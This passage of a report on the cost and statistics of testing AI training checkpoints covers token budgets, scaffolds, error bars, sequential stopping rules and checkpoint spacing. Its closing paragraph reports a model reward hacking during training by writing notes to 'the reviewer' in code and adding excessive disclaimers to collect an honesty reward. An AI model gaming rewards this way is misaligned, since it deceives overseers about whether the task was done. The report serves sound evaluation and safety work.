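| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
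| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small largely because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. FrontierMath's average comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

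On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and a model giving medical advice gets no such feedback.

Many questions about biological weapons resemble HealthBench in this respect, since a model cannot test a laboratory protocol from inside a sandbox. If the comparison holds, a small budget may be enough for them, and testing every checkpoint would be cheap. But larger budgets helped a good deal on Humanity's Last Exam, which also consists of questions without tools, even when the model was not told whether its answers were right. An evaluator would have to run a biology question set at several budgets before settling on a small one.

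A low limit can also be useful. METR points out in a 2026 note on ways to measure agents that a fixed budget is good enough when scores level off early, and that a low budget can keep a test hard enough to distinguish strong models. Tests with a 2.5-million-token limit might therefore detect a change between two checkpoints, but they would not show how dangerous either checkpoint could be when used by someone willing to spend more.

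#### The budget and the bill

A token limit caps the cost of an attempt, but most attempts cost less. Successful attempts can stop as soon as the program confirms the answer, and failed ones often end early too. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when a small model judged that the last three or more submissions were the same. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of unsolved attempts ended this way rather than by running out of tokens. This helps explain how AISI could allow 50 million tokens and pay an average of only $10.

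Terminal-Bench was the exception, with about a third of attempts running out of tokens when the model got no feedback on its submissions. Its long command-line tasks are closer to hacking than those in the other benchmarks, so a developer planning a hacking suite should expect more attempts to reach the token limit.

Irregular suggests choosing each attempt's budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 each and 30% succeed, a success costs about $33. Cost per success is high at tiny budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for somebody buying useful work, but it is less suitable for a safety test, because a well-funded attacker might pay far more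 than the minimum for one working intrusion.

### Published bills

Evaluators rarely publish enough information to work out what a test cost. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources that reported results on their seven benchmarks, and 42 of those sources did not give a token budget.

The best-documented exception is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports spending $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at September 2025 token prices. On average, an attempt cost $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens. AISI's limit of 50 million tokens is more than 400 times as many.

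It also comes to $16 per million tokens, against 93 cents for the cached attempt on Opus 5. Some of the models were expensive. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Short attempts also involve less rereading, and at least one published bill, $2,829 for a single pass through the GAIA web research questions, leaves out caching. These numbers are from 2025 and should not be scaled up to price a test in late 2026.

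| Test | Year | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 2024 | 75 machine-learning competitions, one attempt each, with o1-preview | about $5,500 |
| RE-Bench | 2024 | Seven AI research tasks, one attempt each, processors only | $140–$840 |
| PaperBench | 2025 | 20 papers, one attempt each, with o1, including grading | about $9,500 |
| ResearchGym | 2026 | Five AI research tasks, three attempts each | $540–$1,260 |
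| AISI hacking tasks | 2026 | One attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens | $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Irregular hacking tasks | 2026 | One attempt with a limit of 1,000 steps | under $1 to about $100 |

The two rows for hacking tasks are the most useful for pricing dangerous capability tests because they are recent and cover the abilities in question. Irregular's costs depended heavily on difficulty. Easy challenges cost less than $1 per attempt on average, most hard ones cost up to $20, and a few came close to $100.

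METR's evaluations are among the best known, but their cost is hard to estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 attempts, six per task, followed by a check that the model had enough tokens, but it gives no cost. If every attempt matched the 10-million-token example, the full set would cost about $9,250, though many of METR's tasks are short and would use far fewer tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data and learned that the data would not directly answer his question, because METR tries to find the best performance a model can reach, whatever the cost.

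The longest tasks are starting to need much larger budgets. Epoch AI's MirrorCode test asks a model to rebuild an existing program from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that AISI says would take an engineer weeks. An attempt of that size would cost about $925 at the cached rate in the example, or $5,200 without caching.

### The cost of the scaffold

The same model can cost very different amounts to run on the same task under two scaffolds, because the scaffold determines how much text the model sees at each step, how often the transcript is summarised, the number of retries and when the run stops. The descriptions of Anthropic's web browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to every request, while the description of its command-line tool adds 325. Over 100 steps, the browser descriptions use about 660,000 tokens of the budget, although with caching they cost only about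 33 cents.

The Hugging Face article cites a $22,000 experiment by the Exgentic project, which found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. The article also compares agents on a web-browsing benchmark, where one built on Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while one built on SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. That ninefold gap in cost reflects both the scaffold and the model. Differences between models probably explain some of the 33-fold range too.

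More spending does not reliably raise scores, either. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting models to reason harder lowered accuracy in most of their runs. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, because AISI used the extra compute to let agents take more steps and try again, whereas Kapoor and colleagues used it to have them think longer at each step.

When a developer tests one model repeatedly during training, the scaffold is one of the few costs it can cut without making the tasks easier. But McFadyen and colleagues, who used one simple scaffold throughout, warn that a purpose-built one can raise a model's score considerably, so testing with the cheapest set-up may underestimate the danger. Changing scaffolds between checkpoints would make the scores hard to compare.

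A faulty scaffold can also waste all the money spent on its runs. After paying for the runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one scaffold on a customer-service benchmark had leaked test data to the agent, so they had to discard that scaffold's results.

### Tasks that need their own processors

In tests of AI research ability, the processors the agent uses to train other models can cost more than the agent's own tokens, and their share of the total cost grows as tokens get cheaper.

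MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of 75 machine-learning competitions, gives the agent 24 hours on one A10 GPU for each competition. One attempt at all 75 takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which brought the total to about $5,500. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, the same tokens would cost about $810 even without caching, and GPU time would make up 77% of the total instead of about half.

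The split between token and processor costs differs between tests. PaperBench gives the agent 12 hours on the same kind of chip, worth about $18, compared with roughly $400 of tokens per paper. ResearchGym allows only $10 of tokens per task but up to 24 hours on a processor. A developer could lower the processor cost by allowing less time, but an agent that can run only a few experiments, like one with few tokens, has less chance to show what it can do.

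An evaluation that counts only tokens can therefore misjudge both the agent's cost and its ability. METR (2026) proposes adding up the cost of tokens, experiments and human labour, then finding the budget at which people become better value than the agent. METR tried this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, where it estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agent's cost has to include every training run it launches, because an agent could otherwise look cheap while running hundreds of uncounted experiments.

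### A suite for one checkpoint

These figures are enough to estimate roughly what it costs to test one checkpoint once on question sets, hacking and AI research. The suite below is an illustration, not any developer's actual practice. It uses AISI's average cost for capture-the-flag attempts, the limit of about $80 that McFadyen and colleagues list for an attempt at The Last Ones, and list prices elsewhere. The price of each research task covers the 10-million-token agent from the first example and the task's share of RE-Bench's processors at $2.50 an hour.

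| Part of the suite | Attempts | Cost per attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, ten attempts each | 10,000 | about 2 cents | $210 |
| 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five attempts each | 355 | $10 | $3,550 |
| One simulated network attack, five attempts | 5 | $80 | $400 |
| Seven AI research tasks, five attempts each | 35 | $29–$129 | $1,000–$4,500 |
| Total | | | $5,200–$8,700 |

The total excludes the cost of staff, any grading by a second model, and sandboxes. Sandboxes that need no GPU are cheap. Anthropic, for example, charges 8 cents an hour to host an agent's session.

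The token budget affects the capture-the-flag row more than any other. If every attempt cost AISI's maximum of $60, that row would rise to $21,300 and the whole suite to between $23,000 and $26,000. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the row would cost at most about $900 on the assumptions of the 100-step example, but most of the hardest tasks would go unsolved.

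## How many tasks and attempts a usable score needs

The hacking part of the suite priced above has 71 tasks with five attempts at each, or 355 attempts for about $3,550. The number of attempts needed depends on how precise the score has to be. Dangerous capability tests require high precision because a developer may need to notice a model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts.

### The error in a success rate

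Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of 355 attempts. Another 355 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much such figures typically vary. For a pass/fail score it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent attempts. Here it comes to 1.6 percentage points. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so the developer can put it between about 7% and 13%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

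Five attempts at the same task are not independent, though, since a task that is too hard for the model will probably defeat it all five times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks and splits the error into two parts. The variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, is

variance = (V + R ÷ K) ÷ T

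where T is the number of tasks, K is the number of attempts at each, V is the variation in difficulty between tasks, and R is the run-to-run variation on a single task. Extra attempts shrink only R. Once R ÷ K is small compared with V, more attempts achieve almost nothing.

Miller works through a case in which the model's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes V 1/12 and R 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but even unlimited attempts cut it by only two-thirds. With 71 tasks, five attempts at each give a standard error of 4.1 points, and unlimited attempts would give 3.4. One attempt at each of 355 tasks would give 2.7.

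Real agents show a similar split. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings on 500 software repair tasks, running each ten times. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One combination averaged 34.4%, and its score typically moved by 1.5 points from run to run. The simple formula gives an error of 2.1 points for 500 independent attempts, so run-to-run noise explains about half the variance of a single run's score, and the choice of tasks explains the rest.

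Tasks can also resemble each other, which leaves fewer independent observations. When Miller accounted for groups of related questions, the standard error tripled on one reading benchmark and nearly doubled on a multilingual one. A hacking suite with several tasks built around the same weakness would have this problem too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If so, evaluators would need about three to six times as much data to get the precision they believe they already have.

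Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, does not remove all the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues still saw scores vary at a temperature of zero, because the software that serves models is not perfectly repeatable. Miller warns that lowering the temperature can even increase the part of the variance that repeats cannot remove. If a model answers one true/false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a temperature of zero makes it get the first right and the second wrong every time. In Miller's example, this triples that part of the variance.

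Multiple-choice questions that need no reasoning take less compute to score, because the developer can read off the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer instead of sampling answers and counting. In the evenly spread case, one such pass is as precise as unlimited sampling. This method suits pretraining checkpoints, which have not yet learned to reason at length, but it doesn't work for agentic tasks.

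A developer can run a pilot to measure V and R, then use them to decide how many attempts to make. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes running 100 questions ten times each and raising K until R ÷ K is small. For hacking tasks at $10 an attempt, a pilot of that size would cost $10,000, nearly three times as much as the 355 attempts it was meant to plan. Reusing an earlier model's logs would be cheaper, but R changes as a model improves and is largest on tasks the model solves about half the time.

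### When the model never succeeds

Early checkpoints may fail every attempt at the hardest tasks. The standard error formula then gives zero, which is wrong because a model with a 1% chance of success would still fail all of 50 attempts about 60% of the time.

When a model fails every attempt, the useful figure is the highest success rate that could plausibly produce that result. If the true rate is p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no success in 300 attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts, which would cost about $30,000 at AISI's average price.

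The rule also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are ten tries at each of 30 tasks, and that the model either always solves a given task or never does. The repeats then add no information, so the developer has only 30 observations and can conclude only that the model solves fewer than about 10% of tasks like these.

Some evaluators see results close to that extreme. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports more than 5,000 runs of small coding agents. About two-thirds of the tasks in a fixed set went unsolved in every run, and the baseline agent's total barely changed when the experimenters ran it again. The paper concludes that only new tasks, from software projects that no earlier experiment has used, can settle whether one agent is better than another. Each such test uses up its tasks, so the supply of new ones limits how often a developer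 can run it.

Even a 1% success rate can matter because an attacker can try again. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

Estimating pass@k takes no extra compute if the developer already has at least k attempts at each task. If a model solved a task once in ten attempts, a random five of those attempts would include the success half the time, so the task's estimated pass@5 is 50%. Pass@k is the better measure of danger when a failed attempt costs the attacker only money, as in searching downloaded software for flaws, while pass@1 is better when a failure may alert the defenders, as in a break-in.

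### Detecting a rise between checkpoints

A developer also needs to know whether a checkpoint is more capable than an earlier one. Suppose the earlier checkpoint succeeded 10% of the time and the developer wants to notice a rise to 20%. The number of attempts depends on two further choices. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of noticing the rise if it is real, usually 80%. The standard formula is

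n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. This gives 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 independent attempts at each checkpoint. *evalci* (2026) describes an open-source library that does this calculation and can also simulate cases in which the two models find the same tasks hard.

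The table gives the number of attempts for other rises. The last column applies a stricter standard for a developer that makes 100 such comparisons.

| Rise to detect | Attempts per checkpoint, one comparison | Attempts per checkpoint, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 60 | 140 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 470 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 1,600 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 670 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 5,500 |

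Getting 200 independent attempts requires 200 different tasks, and the hacking suite has 71. Under Miller's assumption that difficulty is evenly spread, repeated attempts at 71 tasks can never give a more precise score than 213 independent attempts would. Matching the precision of 200 would take about 31 attempts at each task, or 2,200 in all.

Running both checkpoints on the same tasks recovers some of this loss. If mostly the same tasks are hard for both, the developer can compare them task by task, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. In one of Miller's examples, where the correlation between the two models is 0.5, this cuts the variance by a third, which would reduce the attempts needed from 200 to about 130. Checkpoints from the same training run are probably more strongly correlated. Pass/fail scores gain less because run-to-run noise does not cancel.

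Some tasks improve more than others, and repeating evaluations can't average out that difference. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether models could improve their own scaffold, in 27 separate series of revisions. With one evaluation of each version, the smallest average gain the study could reliably detect was about 6.4 points. Unlimited repeats would have lowered that only to about 5.9, because the gains differed so much between series. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost.

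Even on a single task, detecting a small difference in performance takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculates that detecting a model upgrade on one coding task takes about 21 runs with each model, and that telling the tested coding agents apart takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

#### False alarms over many checkpoints

If a model's ability never changes and the tests are independent, testing 100 checkpoints at the 5% level gives a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm. Half of these alarms would be apparent drops in ability, which a safety team could ignore, but the chance of at least one apparent rise is still 92%. Comparing every checkpoint with the same early baseline makes the errors correlated, so if the baseline scores low by chance, dozens of later checkpoints will look improved.

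The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 100 checkpoints, each comparison has to pass at the 0.05% level, so the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.48 and the number of attempts per checkpoint rises from about 200 to about 470. At $10 per attempt, each checkpoint costs $4,700 instead of $2,000.

*evalci* describes a library that offers two less conservative corrections. Holm's method applies the strictest threshold to the most statistically significant result, a slightly looser one to the next, and so on until a result fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. Both methods need all the results at once, but a developer in the middle of a training run has to decide about checkpoint 12 before checkpoint 13 exists.

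Retesting avoids this difficulty. A developer could run 200 attempts on every checkpoint and, whenever the score appears to have risen, run 400 new attempts on both that checkpoint and the baseline. Over 100 checkpoints, the chance that a false rise passes both tests is about 6%, and the developer would still catch 78% of real rises from 10% to 20%. If ability never changed, the developer would retest two or three times and average about 220 attempts per checkpoint.

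The fresh attempts matter because a score that stands out among many is likely to be partly luck. In the experiments on small coding agents, three modified agents led their initial comparisons, but none of the gains held up on new tasks. Two disappeared, and the third, at 4.1 points, was large compared with run-to-run noise but varied too much between software projects to count as an improvement.

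### Stopping when the answer is clear

Running a fixed number of attempts is wasteful when the first few dozen already give a clear answer. Sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories, checks the evidence after every attempt and stops as soon as it is strong enough.

To decide whether a checkpoint's success rate is 10% or 20%, the developer keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are at 20% to how likely they are at 10%. Each success doubles the ratio because it is twice as likely at 20%, and each failure multiplies it by 0.89 because it is slightly less likely. The developer raises an alarm if the ratio passes 16 and clears the checkpoint if it falls below 0.21. These limits give a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real rise.

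On average, the test takes about 37 attempts when the rate is 10% and 43 when it is 20%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 69. All three numbers are well below 200 because both tests compare the score with a fixed 10% threshold, rather than with another checkpoint's noisy score, and check only for increases.

The gain is larger with many checkpoints. Correcting for 100 tests raises the alarm limit from 16 to 1,600 but barely changes the limit for clearing a checkpoint. The test then takes an average of about 44 attempts on a checkpoint with a 10% rate and 126 on one with a 20% rate, compared with 175 for a fixed-size test. If most checkpoints are below the danger line, a developer can clear them with few attempts and use most of its attempts on the doubtful ones.

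Sequential testing saves much less when the dangerous rate is very low, because each failed attempt carries little information. To distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with a 5% chance of either error, the developer would need about 325 failures in a row before clearing the checkpoint. The rule of three gives nearly the same number. The method also works best when attempts run one after another. A developer that starts all 71 tasks at once to finish quickly has already spent the compute on them by the time the first results arrive.

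#### AISI's optstop

The best-documented tool of this kind is optstop, which AISI released as an add-on to its Inspect software in August 2026. It stops testing when the estimated success rate is precise enough, whether that rate is high or low. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), the software repeatedly calculates a credible interval, the range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability (97% by default), and stops once that range is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points.

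Under the rule, the software stops repeating a task once the model's results on it are consistent, and skips the rest of a group of tasks once the group's average is precise enough. A statistical model combines information across tasks while allowing their difficulty to differ, so that a task with two attempts counts less than one with ten. The software also stops if the uncertainty interval is no longer shrinking, even if the estimate isn't precise enough.

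Pilditch tested optstop on 200 questions with ten attempts at each, using mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing benchmarks. All the planned attempts ran, and optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Across nine settings, it would have skipped 57–97% of attempts. The shortened runs gave scores within 0.006 of the full runs on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

None of the benchmarks involved agentic tasks, and the savings are relative to a plan of about 2,000 attempts. For pass/fail scores, the software stopped after 318 attempts when the model succeeded about 5% of the time and after 815 when it succeeded about half the time. At that precision, stopping early would usually save few or no attempts on a 355-attempt hacking suite. A looser target does save attempts in small suites. On two question benchmarks with 500 planned attempts each, allowing an interval 20 points wide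 cut the number to 63 on one and 24 on the other.

Savings were greatest, at 93–97%, for continuous scores, because a graded result carries more information than a pass/fail one. Pilditch recommends graded scoring where the task allows it. In a simulated network attack, for example, a developer could give credit for each stage the model completes and would need fewer attempts to see progress.

Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that "a single rare success can be the whole point of the test." When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points requires an interval no wider than 1 point.

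Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data in which the model succeeded in 0.65% of 2,000 attempts. Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 attempts and estimated a success rate of 2.7%. With it, the software ran 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%, which is much closer to the actual rate but reduces the saving in attempts to about 55%. Pilditch applied the safeguard to success rates below 10%, while the released version applies it below 1%, so a developer looking for rare successes may want to raise that threshold.

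The intervals are also less reliable than stated. In another simulation, 94% intervals contained the true rate about 80% of the time. They never contained a true rate of zero, because the model keeps every task's estimated rate above about 0.25%. For an early checkpoint with no ability, the rule of three is simpler and safer.

The software lets a developer start each checkpoint's estimate from the previous checkpoint's score, which Pilditch notes can lead to earlier stopping. But this also pulls the new estimate towards the old one, making it harder to detect the changes the test is meant to find. Pilditch estimates that 10 to 20 tasks are usually enough to override a wrong starting point, so a developer that uses earlier scores this way should set a minimum number of tasks well above that.

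AISI recommends running optstop in "shadow mode" first, as Pilditch did, so that the evaluation finishes as planned and the software only reports what it would have saved. A developer could do this for the first few checkpoints and check whether scores from the shortened runs would have changed any decisions.

### Running fewer tasks

Another way to save is to leave out tasks that add little information. Much of this work uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to design exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them:

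chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The information from one attempt at a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. It is highest when p is 50% and about 25 times lower when p is 1%, so tasks that every checkpoint fails can't show which checkpoint is more capable.

Question sets can be run with far less compute. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that Perlitz and colleagues cut the compute for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. Another team cut a 14,000-question knowledge test to 100 questions and estimated the full score with an error of about 2%.

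For agent benchmarks, the article reports savings of only 2 to 3.5 times, and it identifies no general method for tests in which the agent trains models. Agent benchmarks often have only dozens of tasks, and each result is noisy. This limits the benefit for checkpoint testing, because the savings are largest on the cheapest tests. The question set in the illustrative suite costs about $210 out of a total of at least $5,200, so even a hundredfold reduction would save only about 4%.

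*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks across seven benchmarks, and the ranking of agents stayed close to the original. The smaller set was much less reliable for estimating the agents' actual scores, and the share of the variation in scores it could predict fell from 90% to 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold.

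This is a serious weakness for safety testing. A ranking is enough to choose between two products, but a danger threshold requires an absolute level, such as whether the model can complete a particular kind of attack at least 20% of the time. Ndzomga calls the method inappropriate for absolute claims about capability. The method also drops the hardest tasks, which add noise to a ranking but may be the only ones that matter for a threshold. In a hacking evaluation, one success on a task that no earlier model had solved could be the most important result.

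The tasks in the middle band also change during training. Tasks that half of the earlier checkpoints solved may be trivial for later ones, and Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability can make the selection obsolete. A developer would then have to rerun the full suite to choose a new set, just when a dangerous ability might be appearing. Building the first set takes full results from about five to fifteen agents. Some benchmarks have too few suitable tasks. In one on scientific coding, only 4 of 65 fell in the band.

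Item response theory could still be useful if the developer chose tasks near the danger threshold instead of tasks suited to the typical model. If the threshold is an attack that takes a skilled person ten hours, the most informative tasks are those that a model at that level would solve about half the time. Choosing them requires a good estimate of each task's difficulty. Pilditch points out that such estimates may not exist for new or safety-critical tests, although the human completion times that AISI and METR collect would be a starting point.

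Randomly dropping tasks avoids the need for difficulty estimates, but the number of tasks needed varies widely. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to find what share of the tasks was needed to tell which of two agents was better. A partial run was enough if it rarely led to the wrong verdict, included tasks of every type, and left at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided. The share needed was 15% on a benchmark of everyday app use, 25% on one of customer service, and 90% on a set of software repairs. On another version of the software set, even 95% was not enough.

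On the hardest benchmark, a cautious rule could keep error rates low by leaving close cases undecided, but too many comparisons were then left without a result. Neighbouring checkpoints are likely to produce many close cases, so a developer should expect to need most of the suite unless it looks only for large changes. Huang found that smaller task sets were sufficient when the rule required a lead of 5 or 10 points instead of any lead.

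Random subsets are even less suitable for finding rare successes. Abbas and colleagues check new evaluations on a random 10–20% of the data, or on $100 worth, and warn that this can miss rare but important cases. If a model can solve exactly one of 71 tasks, a random half of the suite will leave that task out about half the time.

### Ending hopeless attempts early

The remaining way to save is to shorten each attempt. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains two small programs on the records of earlier agents, one to recognise attempts that will succeed and the other to recognise those that will fail. The programs check each new attempt after every step, using signs such as repeated commands, unchanged error messages and the time since the last edit. When either program's confidence is high enough, the software ends the attempt and records the predicted result. The check is very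 fast and runs on an ordinary processor.

Across three agent benchmarks, this saved 13–26% of steps, and 89–97% of its predictions were correct. It saved a larger share of input tokens, up to 44%, because the transcript an agent rereads at each step is longest at the end of an attempt. Agents' scores moved by one or two points on average, and their ranking hardly changed.

For a hacking test, most of the benefit would have to come from predicting failures, because a capture-the-flag attempt already ends when the model submits the correct text. But wrongly predicting failure can hide a dangerous capability. On Terminal-Bench, the benchmark closest to hacking, about one in ten attempts that the software stopped as failures would have succeeded. Scores fell most for some of the strongest agents, including one using Claude Opus 4.5 that scored 4.6 points lower than it would have in a full run.

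A newer model is probably harder to predict, because the programs learn what failure looks like from older ones. UK AISI found that recent models can still succeed late in a long hacking attempt. A program trained on agents that rarely did so would stop these models at the point where the older agents gave up.

A developer could limit this bias by letting a random fifth of the attempts marked as failures run to the end and counting each late success among them as five. The score would then be correct on average, and the developer would keep about 80% of the savings from stopping predicted failures early. But the estimate would be noisier, especially if late successes are rare. If one success can cross the threshold, the saved tokens may not justify a four-in-five chance of stopping a successful attempt that was marked as a failure.

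## How the number of checkpoints multiplies the cost

Stopping early and running fewer tasks reduce the cost of testing one checkpoint, but the developer pays that cost again for each checkpoint it tests. The illustrative suite costs $5,200 to $8,700 per checkpoint, so testing four checkpoints costs at most $35,000 and testing a thousand costs up to $8.7 million. The total depends mostly on how the developer spaces its tests.

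### Equal steps or equal ratios

A developer can test after every fixed amount of training, such as each 0.1% of the run. Or it can test each time training compute has grown by a fixed ratio r, in which case

number of tests = ln(final compute ÷ starting compute) ÷ ln(r)

Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations is a hundredfold increase in compute. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase, the formula gives 3.3, so it tests three or four times. If it tests at every 1.25-fold increase, it tests about 21 times.

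| Spacing | Tests between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations | Largest possible gap, as a share of the run | Cost of the illustrative suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourfold increase | 3 or 4 | 75% | $16,000–$35,000 |
| Every doubling | 7 | 50% | $36,000–$61,000 |
| Every 1.25-fold increase | 21 | 20% | $109,000–$183,000 |
| Every 0.1% of the run | about 1,000 | 0.1% | $5.2–$8.7 million |

Spacing checkpoints by compute ratio makes sense because models tend to improve by similar amounts each time compute doubles. On that pattern, going from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ operations changes a model about as much as going from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step takes 50 times as much compute. If checkpoints are instead spaced equally, at every 0.1% of a 10²⁶-operation run, each step raises total compute by 10% just after 10²⁴ operations but by only 0.1% near the end, when neighbouring checkpoints are almost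 identical.

Spacing tests by a fixed ratio of training compute leaves the longest gaps late in the run. With 1.25-fold steps, the last gap is 20% of the run, or 18 days if the run lasts 90 days at a steady pace. Twenty-one equally spaced tests would cost the same and leave gaps of only about four days. The 1.25-fold steps also put about half the tests before 10²⁵ operations, in the first nine days, when the checkpoint is probably weaker than models the developer has already released.

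*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes the reverse, testing more often as a new model approaches the performance of the last frontier model. A developer could combine the two approaches by spacing tests at wide ratios until a checkpoint matches the developer's previous model, then at short, equal steps. Most of the tests would then fall where the model might have new capabilities.

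Spacing tests by ratios of compute also works badly in RL. In the earlier example with both stages, RL multiplies the run's total compute by only 1.32. A developer who tests each time total compute grows 1.25-fold would therefore test only once during RL, even though the model gets most of its practice at long tasks there. Spacing RL tests by days or training steps avoids this.

### The Pythia models

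EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models, released 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia models, or 2,464 in all, so that others could study how abilities develop during training. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) pointed out that testing checkpoints like these can cost more than pretraining the models.

The reason is that a benchmark stays the same size however little training the model has had. By the earlier formula, E ÷ 3D, testing takes as many operations as pretraining when

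tokens per checkpoint = 3D ÷ number of checkpoints

where D is the number of pretraining tokens. Suppose a small research model is pretrained on 300 billion tokens. With 154 checkpoints, testing catches up with pretraining at about 6 billion tokens per checkpoint. For the illustrative frontier model, with 42 trillion pretraining tokens, the figure is about 820 billion.

In processor time, the small model reaches that point sooner. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, IBM Research found that running its 13-billion-parameter Granite model through HELM could take 1,000 GPU-hours. Testing 154 checkpoints this way would take 154,000 GPU-hours. On the chips and utilisation assumed earlier, pretraining such a model on 300 billion tokens would take about 26,000 GPU-hours. Even if IBM's chips were three times slower than the ones assumed here, testing would take about twice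 as long as pretraining in processor time.

A frontier developer would need a far larger suite for testing to use as many operations as pretraining. With 1,000 checkpoints, the suite would have to use 126 billion tokens per checkpoint, almost 13 times as many as the illustrative agentic suite. That is enough for 126 attempts at 1 billion tokens each, the amount a recent model used on Epoch AI's longest program-rebuilding tasks, or about 1,000 attempts with caching. Frontier developers could therefore face the Pythia problem if they test every checkpoint on tasks that take a person weeks, but shorter tasks are unlikely to cause it.

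### What an earlier warning is worth

Frequent testing shortens the time between a dangerous ability appearing and the developer finding out. It can also reduce how much training is lost if the developer responds to a bad result by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the data or the training tasks.

Anthropic lost three days of training this way in February 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task, during the RL stage of Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviors, changed the training environments and resumed training.

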